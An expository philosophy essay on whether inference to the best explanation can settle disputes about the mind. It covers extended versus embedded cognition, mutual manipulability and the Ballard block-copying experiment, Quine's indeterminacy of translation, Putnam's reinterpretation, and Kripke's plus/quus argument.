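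Suppose you want to speak to your best friend, who is the only other person in the room. A psychologist might propose that you keep a detailed picture of the room in your head, constantly update it, and search it for something that matches your memory of your friend. On an embedded account, you rely on nobody else being there and just look for signs of life. This account gives psychologists something new to investigate, which is how people use their surroundings to save mental work, without treating the room as part of your mind.

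Rupert argued that embedded cognition can accommodate the discoveries that make extended cognition attractive. If the two explain those discoveries equally well, then other things being equal we should prefer embedded cognition, because it requires less change to existing theory. His later essay *Extended cognition and the priority of cognitive systems* (2012) calls this the "conservatism-or-simplicity argument". He also warned against assuming that whatever we must mention to understand something is part of it. Historians can't fully understand Germany's invasion of Poland without knowing about the German economy in the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion.

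### Replacing "part" with "cause"

Both sides thus treated explanatory value as evidence about where minds end. In *Inference to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, a talk published as a paper the following year, Sprevak (2009) raised the possibility that this reasoning might support neither side.

His argument depends on how easily we can turn an extended explanation into an embedded one. We only have to redescribe an outside object as a cause that affects someone's thinking instead of as part of that thinking. Suppose the woman with the umbrella hangs it on the door handle whenever she hears a bad forecast. On the extended account, the hanging umbrella is part of her memory that rain is likely. On the embedded account, it is a prompt she has set up for a memory inside her head. Both accounts predict that she will take the umbrella when she leaves, and that she may forget it if someone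 tidies it into a cupboard.

We can treat Otto in the same way. On the embedded account in *Extended mathematical cognition*, he stores information in his surroundings by writing it down, then relies on them instead of on his brain. Wheeler illustrates the difference between embedded and extended cognition with someone who solves a jigsaw partly by moving the pieces about. The pieces only help the person think if this is embedded cognition, but if it is extended cognition, they are physically part of the thinking, in the same sense as the person's neurons.

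The extended account implies that the notebook is part of Otto's mind and the embedded account implies that it isn't, so they can't both be true. Yet both explain his walk to the museum by the same series of events. So neither account passes the third step of Lycan's version, because each has a competitor that explains the facts just as well. Sprevak concluded that anyone who wants to support or criticise extended cognition should do it in some other way.

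Rupert would say that conservatism breaks the tie. But according to Hvorecký and Miłkowski's *Theoretical virtues of cognitive extension*, Sprevak's paper also argues that cognitive science, in practice, does not distinguish between causes of thinking and parts of it. A psychologist who times people solving jigsaws by hand can publish the results without deciding whether the pieces belong to anyone's mind. If most research is like this, science has no established answer about the pieces for a conservative to preserve. A conservative could still preserve the habit of treating the organism as the thing that thinks, but researchers may have adopted that habit because organisms are easy to bring into a laboratory.

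In 2010, Matthew Barker defended a broader claim. According to Hvorecký and Miłkowski, he argued that neither tests nor theoretical virtues, in particular simplicity and unification, could distinguish the two views. Such virtues could fail to help because each account is simpler in one respect and more complicated in another, and they unify different cases. Clark's account unifies Otto with Inga, while Rupert's unifies Otto at home with his notebook and Otto in the bath without it, since the same organism does the thinking in both places. Someone who says that one kind of unity matters more has probably already decided what a mind is.

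One could also deny that the two accounts conflict. Hvorecký and Miłkowski cite Vincent Müller's view that the extended-mind thesis is about the use of words. If he is right, Sprevak's argument would rest on a false assumption, that only one account can be true. But this would not help Clark or Rupert, because there would be no fact about the notebook for either to infer.

### Copying coloured blocks

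Scientists do sometimes distinguish the parts of a mechanism from things that merely influence it, so perhaps philosophers could borrow their method. The philosopher Carl Craver tried to describe this method in his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*. He called his criterion mutual manipulability. In the version that Baumgartner and Wilutzky, in *Is it possible to experimentally determine the extension of cognition*, discuss, an activity is a component of a larger process if and only if it meets three conditions:

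1. The activity is part of the process in space and time.
2. Some intervention on the activity changes the process.
3. Some intervention on the process changes the activity.

The last two conditions are meant to separate parts from causes. A whole and its parts depend on each other, whereas effects don't affect their causes. For example, more blood flows to certain areas of the brain while people perform a mental task. Craver argued that the extra blood flow is not part of the mechanism for the task, because people could still do the task if someone prevented the increase (reported in Baumgartner and Casini 2025, *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*).

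This criterion appealed to philosophers on both sides because Craver had developed it without extended cognition in mind. In 2012, David Kaplan applied it to an experiment that Dana Ballard and colleagues had published in 1995. The experiment examined how people manage demanding tasks with limited short-term memory.

Ballard and colleagues showed people a screen with three areas: a pattern of coloured blocks (the model), a supply of loose blocks, and an empty workspace. People used a mouse to move the blocks and had to copy the model in the workspace as quickly and accurately as they could, while the researchers recorded their eye movements.

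On a traditional theory, a person copying a block first memorises its colour and position, then picks a matching block from the supply, then puts it in place. This requires two eye movements between areas, from the model to the supply and from the supply to the workspace. But for most blocks, people's eyes moved at least twice between the model and the supply alone. They presumably looked at the model once for the block's colour and again for its position, looking up each fact when they needed it instead of remembering both.

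The researchers then made the task harder by using more complex patterns, removing the model after a time, moving the model and the supply further apart, or telling people to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen. In each case, people took longer and made more mistakes. Ballard and colleagues concluded that eye movements were "an integral part of the economical execution of the task".

That phrase is ambiguous. Everyone can agree that people move their eyes as part of copying the blocks, just as they move the mouse. Kaplan claimed that the eye movements are also part of the mental process of matching the blocks. Giving people the task changes how their eyes move, and making them hold their eyes still changes how well they match the blocks, so the influence appears to run both ways. If Kaplan is right, some thinking takes place partly outside the brain, though still within the body.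 He would need a further experiment to show that a notebook can be part of a mental process too.

### Why the experiment cannot decide

Baumgartner and Wilutzky begin with the condition that the activity be part of the process. The two sides disagree about whether eye movements are part of block matching, so nobody can assume an answer. Baumgartner and Wilutzky therefore set this condition aside and ask whether the other two conditions could settle the dispute alone.

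Craver's criterion requires surgical interventions, which change one thing and affect another only by way of the first. Suppose block matching consists of brain activity and eye movements together. Then nobody can change the matching without directly changing at least one of those parts, just as a conductor can make a choir louder only by getting its singers to sing louder. So when the researchers give someone the task, they start the matching and the eye movements together, and the matching does not cause the eye movements. Philosophers call an intervention fat-handed when it directly changes both things in this way.

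The same is true of processes inside the brain. If matching consists entirely of neural activity, researchers can't change it surgically and thereby change the neurons. Baumgartner and Wilutzky infer that, on Craver's criterion, no thought has any physical parts. They reject the criterion because only someone who believed in immaterial minds, or didn't believe in minds, could accept that conclusion. Their argument assumes that a mental process is not identical to its physical parts taken together. Most participants in the debate accept this assumption, but anyone who doesn't could say that the conductor has changed one thing that can be described in two ways.

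A natural repair is to permit fat-handed interventions when they target both a process and its parts. James Woodward, whose theory of causation Craver had used, proposed a similar change in 2015. But then we have to know what the parts of the process are before we can tell which interventions to permit. Kaplan could say that people who hold their eyes still lose part of their matching process. An opponent could say that they lose a source of information, and that their matching, which happens in the brain, gets worse as a result. Both accounts would predict the slower times and extra mistakes that the researchers found.

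Even a researcher who knew which interventions to permit could not tell from the results alone whether eye movements are part of matching. An intervention that directly changes both is a common cause of the two changes, and two things with a common cause will vary together whether or not one is part of the other. For every model in which an activity is part of a process, Baumgartner and Wilutzky describe another that fits the same experimental results, in which the two are separate and only share their causes.

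They conclude that experiments can show that an activity is not part of a mental process but can never show that it is. If researchers could surgically change eye movements and matching independently of each other, that would count against eye movements being part of matching. To establish that eye movements are part of matching, researchers would have to show that every possible way of changing one also directly changes the other. No finite series of experiments could prove this, and even if one did, the model with common causes would still fit the results. A negative result in one case would not refute extended cognition either, which requires only that at least one mental process extends beyond the brain.

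Baumgartner and Wilutzky think that if no experiment ever separates two activities, the model with parts explains why, while the model with common causes leaves it as a coincidence. The model with parts also makes a bolder prediction, that no future experiment will separate them. But the model with common causes is simpler, because it contains fewer kinds of dependence, and in the case of extended cognition it probably fits better with what most cognitive scientists accept. They expect each side to favour whichever explanatory virtues suit its conclusion.

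However, the two models are not equally plausible for every activity. If decades of research found no way to change someone's thinking without changing her brain, it would be perverse to attribute this to a vast number of common causes. The models are much closer in plausibility for eye movements and notebooks, because the embedded theorist can say, without positing a coincidence, that eye movements supply the brain with information and that Otto's notebook does the same.

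### A criterion based on what lies in between

Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited*, responded to such criticism with a new criterion. They treat a phenomenon as a relation between an input and an output, and count something as a component if it lies causally between the two. In a bicycle, the input is pedalling, the output is movement, and the spindle that connects the two pedals lies between them.

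Baumgartner and Casini describe the criterion as requiring three experimental results. When researchers provide the input but block the component, the output changes. When they stimulate the component, the output occurs. When they provide the input and observe the normal output, they also observe that the component is active. The component's activity must be of the same kind and roughly the same strength in all the experiments. Craver and colleagues call these matched interlevel experiments.

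Several philosophers have used the new criterion to argue about extended cognition. In 2022, one argued that a wearable holographic display and its holograms are parts of the mental process by which a person predicts a protein's structure. That year, Alexander Gillett and colleagues wrote that the criterion "can be used effectively to determine the boundaries of cognition" and urged both sides to adopt it.

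Baumgartner and Casini object that the criterion no longer distinguishes parts from causes. Searching for what lies between an input and an output is searching for causes, but Craver originally aimed to describe a different kind of relation. The objection matters for the notebook because both sides have always agreed that it is one of the causes of Otto's walk.

The choice of input and output also determines the result. If the input is the news of the exhibition and the output is Otto's arrival at the museum, then his notebook lies between them, but so does the pavement he walks on. If the input is the light that reaches his eyes from the page, the notebook comes before the process starts. The experiments can reveal what happens between two chosen points, but Clark and Rupert would choose different points.

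Another objection is that the criterion can show that something is a component but not that it isn't, because Craver and colleagues present passing their tests as sufficient but not necessary for being a component. For example, either of a person's two kidneys can regulate the concentration of the blood, so blocking one may make no difference even though both are components. Similarly, a notebook that fails the tests could still be part of the mind. Baumgartner and Casini think this biases the criterion in favour of extended cognition.

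They also argue that "causally between" is unclear. It might mean only that the input affects the component and the component affects the output, but then the input may not affect the output through the component. Suppose a drug lowers a hormone, and hair grows when the hormone falls below a certain level. If the drug can't lower the hormone that far, it will never make hair grow, even though both links are real. Baumgartner and Casini construct a case in which each link works only in circumstances where the other doesn't, and show that the component still passes all the tests.

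Craver and colleagues also count a bicycle's bottom bracket as a component, even though it holds the spindle in place without responding to the pedalling. If such background supports can be components, it seems that gravity and the friction of the road can be too. The obvious way to exclude these is to say that only parts of the bicycle can be components. Applying the same rule to Otto would require first deciding whether his notebook is part of the thing that thinks.

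Baumgartner and Casini prefer a theory on which the components of a process are a smallest set of its parts such that nothing can change the process without also directly changing at least one of them. On this theory, the impossibility of surgical interventions is evidence that something is a part, rather than an obstacle to finding out. They call this an inference to the best explanation, because only a relation between parts and wholes explains why nobody can break the connection. But their theory still requires that components be parts of the process in space and time. Mechanists can usually assume this when they study a kidney, but whether it is true of a notebook is the question in dispute.

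Their theory also weakens the asymmetry that Baumgartner and Wilutzky found. An activity might belong to another set of components that researchers have not yet tested, as the second kidney does. So the conclusion that something is not part of a process is also provisional, though researchers can become more confident in it as they keep failing to find a suitable set.

### Do the virtues really tie?

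The case against inference to the best explanation depends on extended and embedded explanations being equally good, and Hvorecký and Miłkowski deny that they are. They consider the argument that the two must be equally good because they describe the same causal structure. They reply that a causal structure always explains some particular phenomenon, and that the two approaches define the phenomenon differently.

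Hvorecký and Miłkowski use the example of how people show emotion in front of others. Bowlers who make a strike smile more when they turn towards their friends than when the ball hits the pins, and Olympic medallists show most joy when they shake hands with an official. On an embedded account, the audience influences an emotion that belongs to the athlete, while on an extended account the audience is part of the emotion. Hvorecký and Miłkowski accept that both accounts can explain the findings, but they think the accounts differ when psychologists try to generalise to other phenomena.

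Generalisations are easier to find when the thing under study stays the same. In the 1970s, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon tried to explain human problem-solving by a few features of the mind that do not vary between people or tasks. Simon excluded memory from the system he was studying, and called it an internal environment, because its contents change as people learn. Embedded cognition also gives psychologists a stable object to study, the organism, whereas on an extended account the mind may include a notebook, a jigsaw and a crowd at different times of the same day. Hvorecký and Miłkowski interpret the complaint about "cognitive bloat", that extended minds would include far too much, as a worry about this instability.

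They add that it is often hard to say what an extended mind includes. If language extends the mind, does the mind of someone who memorises a poem extend to the words of the poem, to the whole vocabulary, or to the rules of grammar? Anyone who treats the poem as an object outside the mind doesn't need to answer this question.

This is a serious reply to Barker, because it identifies a virtue on which the accounts seem to differ, but it is less effective against Sprevak. A defender of extended cognition can agree that the brain is the most stable part of an extended mind, and can accept every generalisation that psychologists make about it. Organisms may be convenient to study for the same reason that chemists like pure samples, but that preference doesn't put impure samples outside chemistry. Hvorecký and Miłkowski themselves allow that extended systems of different kinds might obey the same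 abstract principles. They also describe both approaches as research programmes, which guide people who build theories but make few predictions of their own. Their argument gives psychologists a reason to use one programme, but not yet a reason to think that Otto's notebook lies outside his mind.

Conservatism has a similar limitation. Cabrera describes how, for about twenty years, physicists resisted Einstein's 1905 proposal that light comes in particles, because the wave theory of light explained so much else. Their caution was reasonable, but their background beliefs led them away from the truth. They eventually accepted the proposal because observations supported it over the wave theory. If extended and embedded cognition predict the same observations, no such evidence could correct a mistaken preference for the older view.

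In *Explanatory power of extended cognition*, Pöyhönen separates the claim that beliefs can extend outside the head, which concerns everyday talk about minds, from the claim that cognitive processes can, which concerns science. He argues that the Otto example is relevant to the first claim but has little bearing on the second. He thinks we should treat the second claim as a strategy for classifying phenomena rather than a hypothesis that is true or false. Research traditions limited to the head and those that extend beyond it have different explanatory strengths, so psychologists can use both.

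Pöyhönen also answers the objection that notebooks and brains are too different to belong together, arguing that a mechanism can have very dissimilar parts. Some psychiatric disorders, for example, result from social factors combined with processes in the brain. So an extended mechanism for spatial memory could include a map even if the map is not a memory and doesn't resemble one. But he accepts Craver's point, from a 2009 paper, that a mechanism is always a mechanism *for* something. Its boundary therefore depends on what we want to explain, and we can't determine it from a list of natural kinds.

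Pöyhönen's proposal makes good sense of how psychologists work. It is also closer to Sprevak's view than it may seem, since we cannot infer that a classification is true if it is neither true nor false. It leaves open whether Otto believes that the museum is on 53rd Street, because he assigns that question to everyday talk.

Murphy, in *Pluralist Explanationism and the Extended Mind*, objects that Sprevak relies on too narrow a model of the inference. In Lipton's account, on which Sprevak drew, the best explanation depends partly on the background beliefs and interests of whoever is asking. Lipton also stressed that we often want to know why one thing happened rather than another. Murphy thinks that, given these points, explanatory considerations can favour extended cognition in some contexts and embedded cognition in others. He also suggests that we could use such inferences without taking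 them to establish truths about the world.

If we ask why Otto walked to 53rd Street and not 51st, the answer is what he wrote in his notebook. If we ask why he needed a notebook when Inga didn't, the answer is the state of his brain. The extended account may be more natural for the first question and the embedded account for the second. But an embedded theorist can give the first answer, and an extended theorist the second, without changing their minds about the notebook. Murphy's pluralism is therefore a good defence of using explanatory reasoning to choose what to say in a given inquiry. It would help with Sprevak's question only if some background belief favoured one side. That belief would have to be a view about what makes a process mental, and the two sides have never agreed on that.

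### When the inference is inconclusive

Nothing in Sprevak's argument requires that the dispute be about notebooks. Suppose someone infers a hypothesis H because it explains the evidence. The inference is inconclusive if there is a rival hypothesis, R, that meets three conditions:

1. There is a rule that turns every explanation using H into one using R that fits the evidence equally well, including evidence from experiments that nobody has yet performed.
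2. H and R cannot both be true.
3. No explanatory virtue that we have reason to treat as a sign of truth favours H over R.

To defend the inference, someone has to show that one of these conditions fails. The first fails if the rule doesn't hold for some new kind of evidence. If the second fails, the two hypotheses may be the same claim in different words, in which case we don't have to choose between them. Rupert, Clark, and Hvorecký and Miłkowski all in effect challenge the third. If all three conditions hold, it follows only that explanatory success doesn't support H. There may still be a fact about whether H is true, and we may be able to discover it through another kind of argument.

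Two steps in the argument about the notebook depend on the dispute being about location. The rule that replaces "part" with "cause" works only when people disagree about where something ends, so it can't turn the claim that the woman expects rain into the claim that she expects a dry day. The problem of fat-handed interventions arises because a whole and its parts change together. A belief and a desire are not related in that way, so Baumgartner and Wilutzky's argument does not show that experiments can't tell one belief from another.

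The three conditions themselves carry over to beliefs, goals and concepts, but each kind of dispute needs its own rule.

| Dispute | How to turn one explanation into the other | What might favour one of them |
|---|---|---|
| Is the notebook part of Otto's mind? | Replace "part" with "cause" | A stable object of study, or a single account of Otto and Inga |
| Does the woman expect rain? | Change her probabilities and adjust her utilities to compensate | General knowledge of what people value |
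| Does she want to stay dry? | Reverse both her goals and the way she pursues them | Assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as rational |
| Does an animal have the concept of four? | Add the concept, and a blockage that limits its use | Simplicity, or a wider theory of how its beliefs give rise to one another |

The attributions in the last three rows conflict more clearly than the two accounts of Otto do. If the day stays dry, the woman was wrong if she expected rain and right if she didn't. It is harder to accept that this difference is only a matter of wording.

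The evidence also differs. Clark and Rupert already agree about what happens in Otto's brain and notebook, so more detail about either would not settle their disagreement. The rules for the woman and the animal match only behaviour. Anyone who uses them to argue that explanation can't settle what she expects or wants must also show that these or other rules still work once we include what happens inside her. The success of Sprevak's rule for notebooks is no evidence that they do.

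## When two interpretations fit everything, is there a fact about which is right?

W. V. Quine thought that rival translations could fit everything a speaker does, and that learning about the speaker's brain would not help anyone choose between them. In his 1960 book *Word and Object*, he imagined a linguist attempting "radical translation", which is the translation of a language that no outsider has ever translated. She has no dictionary or interpreter, so she can rely only on what people say and the circumstances in which they say it.

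### Rabbits and rabbit parts

A rabbit runs past, and a speaker says "Gavagai". A linguist guesses that this means "There's a rabbit". To check, she says "Gavagai?" on later occasions and finds that people agree when they can see a rabbit and disagree when they can't. She now has a good translation of the sentence, but it is less clear what the word refers to. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear or a foot still attached to the animal. If "gavagai" referred to these parts, people would agree and disagree on exactly the same occasions.

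Suppose the linguist points to a rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and asks whether this is the same gavagai as that. The speaker says yes. Since an ear and a foot are different parts, "gavagai" seems to refer to the whole rabbit rather than a part. But the linguist could ask her question only because she had already translated some phrase as "is the same as". If she translates that phrase as "belongs to the same animal as", the speaker has correctly said that the ear and the foot belong to one animal. She would also have to adjust the words for counting, so that "one gavagai" means something like "the parts of one animal". The encyclopedia entry *Quine Willard van Orman* gives a version with brief stages of a rabbit's life, in which "the same rabbit" becomes "a rabbit stage of the same series". Each change makes up for another, as changes in the umbrella owner's utilities made up for changes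 in her probabilities.

Quine (1970), in *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation*, complained that readers had mistaken this example for his argument. The example concerns only what a term refers to, and both translations agree about when the whole sentence is correct. Quine wanted to show that whole sentences could have translations that contradict each other, and he based his argument on physics.

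### Is translation worse off than physics?

Suppose two physical theories, A and B, contradict each other but fit all possible observations. A linguist has to translate a foreign physicist. She can match his reports of observations with her own, but she has to guess how to translate his theoretical sentences. Her only evidence for a translation is ultimately that the translated sentences imply the right observations. Since A and B imply the same observations, she may be able to translate him as believing either.

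Newton's mechanics gives a simple example. Suppose the physicist says something that the linguist first translates as "The universe as a whole is at rest". She could instead translate his phrase for "at rest" as "moving at 10 kilometres an hour in a certain direction", and adjust everything else he says about absolute motion to match. No experiment could make him say anything that favours one translation over the other. Asking him which theory he believes won't help, because he will answer in the language she is trying to translate.

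Here the first translation is much simpler, and Quine accepted that simplicity can guide a translator. His argument requires cases where the two translations are awkward at different points and work about equally well overall. He thought the linguist's choice would then depend only on which translation she happened to find first.

Quine insisted that this problem is additional to the ordinary underdetermination of physics. Even after we adopt A as our own theory of the world, we can translate the physicist as believing either A or B. *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* explains that rival physical theories disagree about what is going on in the universe, and that Quine thought one of them is true even if no evidence could show which. Two rival translations, however, can agree about every physical state of the speaker and his surroundings,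 and for Quine there are no further facts.

Brain research might reveal what the physicist really believes. Quine cautioned that we should expect a distinct mechanism for every genuinely distinct mental state, but not for every distinction people can express in mental vocabulary. This warning is sensible, but it doesn't show that the distinction between believing A and believing B lacks a mechanism.

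Quine gave a further reason for concentrating on behaviour in *Pursuit of Truth*. He argued that we learn language by observing what other people say and do and by having them correct us, so meaning can't include anything that behaviour leaves hidden. He compared speakers to bushes trimmed to the same outward shape but with different twigs and branches inside. People with differently wired brains can speak the same language, but it doesn't follow that a difference in wiring is never a difference in meaning.

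The step from underdetermination to indeterminacy also depends on Quine's view of what claims about reference mean. According to George (2014), in *Quine's Indeterminacy*, Quine thought that to say a foreigner's word refers to rabbits is only to say that a successful translation pairs it with our word "rabbit". If another translation is equally successful, there is no further fact about which is right. If "refers to" instead named a hidden relation between words and things, as "is the father of" names a relation between people, there would be a fact about which translation was right, even if the evidence fit both equally well. George points out that Quine largely assumed his view of reference rather than defending it.

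Noam Chomsky thought that Quine had found only the underdetermination present in every science. As Hornstein (1998) explains in *Noam Chomsky*, Chomsky argued that Quine had assumed, without evidence, that children begin with a built-in sense of similarity and a few kinds of induction, and learn the rest of their language by association and conditioning. But children hear a limited number of sentences, many of them garbled, and adults seldom correct them systematically. They still come to understand an unlimited number of sentences, so Chomsky inferred that they are born with much of the necessary structure. On his view, knowing a language is a state of the mind and brain, so a linguist's theory of that state, like a physicist's theory, can be true or false even if the evidence fits several theories.

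McGinn, in *Determinacy of Translation*, defends the same position with a comparison from physics. It is logically possible that space obeys Einstein's physics whenever anyone tests it and Newton's at all other times, but nobody concludes from this that there is no fact about what space is like.

A follower of Quine can answer that physics has facts that translation lacks. If Chomsky's supporters say that linguists study the missing facts, the follower can reply that linguistics relies on the notion of meaning in dispute. *Semantic Indeterminacy and Scientific Underdetermination* (2022) describes this exchange. The follower's reply seems too quick in the case of "gavagai". If children are born disposed to treat new words as names for whole objects, thinking of rabbits could differ psychologically from thinking of rabbit parts, and scientists might find the difference without relying on the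 disputed notion of meaning. Chomsky's reply helps less against a reinterpretation that leaves the speaker's psychology unchanged.

### Changing what words refer to

In 1981, Hilary Putnam showed how the sentence "A cat is on a mat" could be reinterpreted to be about cherries and trees and still be true in exactly the same circumstances. A small language can show how this works. It has names for three objects in the umbrella owner's hall and two predicates, "is wet" and "is red". Suppose her umbrella is wet and red, her coat is wet but not red, and her hat is neither.

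The reinterpretation moves everything one place along a cycle, from umbrella to coat, from coat to hat, and from hat to umbrella.

| Expression | Usual interpretation | New interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "the umbrella" | the umbrella | the coat |
| "the coat" | the coat | the hat |
| "the hat" | the hat | the umbrella |
| "is wet" | true of the umbrella and the coat | true of the coat and the hat |
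| "is red" | true of the umbrella | true of the coat |

"The umbrella is wet" is true on the usual interpretation. On the new one, "the umbrella" refers to the coat and "is wet" applies to the coat, so the sentence is still true. "The hat is wet" is still false, because "the hat" now refers to the umbrella, and the new "is wet" doesn't apply to the umbrella. "Something is both wet and red" is still true, but the coat now makes it true instead of the umbrella. Every other sentence in the language also keeps its truth value, including those with "not", "or" and "every", because a predicate applies to an object on the usual interpretation exactly when it applies to the next object in the cycle on the new one.

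The two interpretations still give each sentence the same truth value when the facts change. On the new interpretation, "is wet" applies to an object whenever the object before it in the cycle is wet in the ordinary sense. If the umbrella dries, "is wet" on the new interpretation stops applying to the coat, and "The umbrella is wet" becomes false on both interpretations.

Quine also used reinterpretations of this kind. He suggested that "Tabitha", the name of a cat, could refer to the whole universe apart from the cat, provided we reinterpret other words to match. People would still say "There's Tabitha" in exactly the situations where they had reason to say it before.

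An obvious objection is that umbrellas, not coats, cause people to say "umbrella". Putnam replied that we could reinterpret the word "causes" as well. Lewis thought this missed the point, because someone who thinks causation fixes reference means that causation itself does so, whatever we take the word "causation" to refer to. Lewis seems right. Putnam's argument shows that the truth of our sentences does not fix what our words refer to, which leaves open whether something else does.

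Its consequences for belief are also limited. The woman's belief that her umbrella is wet is true in the same circumstances on both interpretations. Changing reference in this way can therefore make it unclear which objects she is thinking about, but it can't make her expect rain on one interpretation and a dry day on the other.

That would require the contradictory translations of whole sentences that Quine had in mind. He admitted that he had no factual example, since linguists rarely manage radical translation even once, and nobody will do it twice for the same language. But he discussed an artificial example by Gerald Massey, which resembles the device that computes either AND or OR. Massey translates "It's raining and it's cold" as "It isn't raining or it isn't cold", and interprets the speaker as denying that sentence. His translation contradicts the usual one. Quine thought it gratuitous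 to interpret statements that people volunteer as denials. The example is also a weak guide to minds, because someone who denies that it isn't raining or isn't cold still believes that it is raining and cold.

Bostrom, in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, argues that indeterminacy comes in degrees and suspects that the actual degree is not very high. Without a convincing example in which the attributed beliefs conflict, this view seems reasonable.

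### Plus or quus?

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke developed an argument, inspired by Ludwig Wittgenstein, that asks what makes it true that someone means anything at all. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, introduces it with a sum. Suppose that a person has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Someone now asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that when she used "+" in the past she meant not addition but *quus*, which works like this:

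x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57; otherwise, x quus y = 5.

If she meant quus, then to go on using "+" as she did before, she should answer 5.

The sceptic agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125, but asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant plus. Her past answers don't provide such a fact. PhilPapers' *Kripkenstein on Meaning* notes that her whole history of using the sign is compatible with either function. She may remember learning a rule, such as putting two heaps of marbles together and counting the result, but the sceptic can then ask what she meant by "count". Perhaps she meant a procedure that gives 5 when one of the original heaps has 57 or more marbles, and otherwise agrees with counting.

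She could also object that addition is simpler than quus. Kripke replied that simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses about a fact, but the sceptic doubts that there is any such fact.

### Dispositions and mechanisms

A better answer is that, even before anyone asked her, she was disposed to say 125 rather than 5. *An Essay on Saul Kripke's "Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language"* (1990) calls this dispositional account the most plausible candidate for an account of meaning, and Kripke's criticism of it the major part of his attack.

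Kripke made three objections. First, addition applies to infinitely many numbers, but her dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them. Her dispositions rule out quus, but not a function that differs from addition only for numbers she could never handle.

Second, people are disposed to make mistakes. If she tends to forget to carry, she may be disposed to answer 115 to 68 + 57. If she means whatever function her answers fit, then 115 is correct and she means something other than addition. We could say instead that she means the function she would compute if she made no mistakes, but we can't identify her mistakes without knowing which function she means.

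Third, Kripke thought that meaning something by "+" determines what she *should* answer, whereas a disposition determines only what she *would* answer.

Perhaps there is a mechanism in her head that adds, as there is in a calculator. If the mechanism is a program, in the sense of a set of instructions, the sceptic can reinterpret the instructions. If it is a physical device, it is finite, and it may break. Suppose a calculator displays 5 when someone enters 68 + 57. It might be an adder with a loose wire, or it might be working perfectly as a device for computing quus. Everyone can agree on what each wire does and still disagree about whether the calculator has malfunctioned. In practice, we settle this by asking what its designer intended. That only moves the sceptic's question to the designer, and for the woman's brain there may be no designer to ask. (Biological function might take the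 place of a designer's intention.)

The dispositional theory has a good reply if it considers how she gets her answers as well as what they are. At school, she learned the sums of pairs of digits and a rule for carrying. To add 68 and 57, she adds 8 and 7, writes 5, carries 1, and adds 6, 5 and 1 to get 12. A few dispositions like these are enough to generate the sum of any two numbers, however long. She would die before finishing some sums, but she wouldn't need a new disposition for any step. The philosopher Jared Warren has defended a reply of this kind.

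This also helps with the charge of circularity. She would finish a long sum if she had enough time and paper and kept following the same steps, and we can describe these conditions without mentioning addition. Kripke asked how anyone could know what she would do with an enormously enlarged brain. Fodor answered that science often relies on such idealisations. Physicists use a law about gases whose molecules take up no space, and don't need to know what else would be true if such gases existed.

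The reply also explains most mistakes. If she forgets to carry but would correct herself if she checked each step, she has departed from her own procedure. To compute quus, she would need to compare each number with 57 before she began, and she has no disposition to do that. The reply is weaker if she never carries and never accepts correction, but then it is much less clear that she means addition.

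A defender of the dispositional account can say that 125 is correct because it is the sum, and that she should give that answer if she wants to be correct. Her dispositions only need to make it true that she means addition. Kripke's followers will say that this doesn't explain how meaning guides her. Still, on this account her dispositions don't have to contain an instruction for her to obey.

This reply makes a strong case that she doesn't mean quus, but it doesn't settle what her numerals refer to. We could interpret each numeral as referring to twice the usual number, so that "68 + 57 = 125" is about 136, 114 and 250. The equation is still true, since 136 plus 114 is 250, and none of the steps on paper changes. For multiplications to stay true as well, "×" would have to mean half the ordinary product. This is Putnam's method of reinterpretation applied to numbers, and a procedure for manipulating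 digits can't rule it out.

Kripke's sceptic concludes that no fact makes it true that anyone means plus, though he doesn't want people to stop saying that they do. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, he thinks we may say someone means green by "green" if we observe in enough cases that her use agrees with ours. But a community, too, has given only finitely many answers, and its members have finite dispositions. Wright (1984) thinks the community ultimately does no better than the individual when it comes to objective meaning.

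### Should the driver offer a lift?

A tie between two interpretations can affect how we judge an action. Suppose the umbrella owner is walking home in the rain without her umbrella, and a driver wonders whether to offer her a lift. On one interpretation, she wants to stay dry. The other reverses both her goals and how she pursues them, so she wants to get wet but is very bad at achieving this. Suppose both interpretations fit everything that happens inside her, and both predict that she will get in and thank the driver. The lift is a kindness if the first interpretation is right, but it takes advantage of her confusion if the second is.

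Quine would deny that there is a fact about which interpretation is right. In *Pursuit of Truth*, he says that translations are better or worse rather than simply right or wrong, depending on how well they help people converse and negotiate. The driver may therefore choose the interpretation that is easier to use. But if the two are equally useful, no fact about what she wants can determine what he should do. He will have to rely on facts that hold under either interpretation, such as that she shivers when wet. Kripke's sceptic would let him say that she wants to stay dry, because she behaves like other people we say this about. This helps with a neighbour, but less with a creature too unlike us for our usual practice to apply.

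Davidson compared interpretations to temperature scales, which leads to a different result. He thought our sentences record relations between a person's attitudes, as numbers record relations between temperatures. Something that holds on only one scale is not a fact about temperature. For example, 20 is twice 10, but 20°C and 10°C are 68°F and 50°F, so the first temperature is not twice as hot as the second. Yet a cook whose recipe says 200°C and one whose recipe says 392°F will heat their ovens to the same temperature. If two interpretations are related like these scales, converting one into the other must also convert any advice based on it.

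This provides a test of the driver's problem. If someone uses "want" for what other people call dislike, "she wants to get wet" is just an odd way of saying she dislikes it, and everyone should agree to offer the lift. Quine credited Davidson with a similar way of reconciling theories that fit the same evidence, by treating a word they seem to disagree about as two words with the same spelling. But if an interpreter still thinks the driver would do her a favour by leaving her in the rain, the two interpretations are not like Fahrenheit and centigrade. In practice, Davidson would reject the second interpretation as uncharitable before the question came up.

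Dennett would also reject it. His intentional stance, the method of treating a system as a rational agent, rules out an interpretation on which the woman consistently does the opposite of what would serve her goals. But he accepts that other pairs of interpretations can fit equally well. In 1991, he compared attitudes such as belief to patterns in a picture that contains random specks. One can transmit the picture dot by dot, or describe a pattern and list the exceptions. If the second way is shorter, the pattern is real. Two people might find different patterns in the same picture, each with its own exceptions. Dennett thought two interpretations of a person could differ in the same way, with no deeper fact about which one captures what the person really believes.

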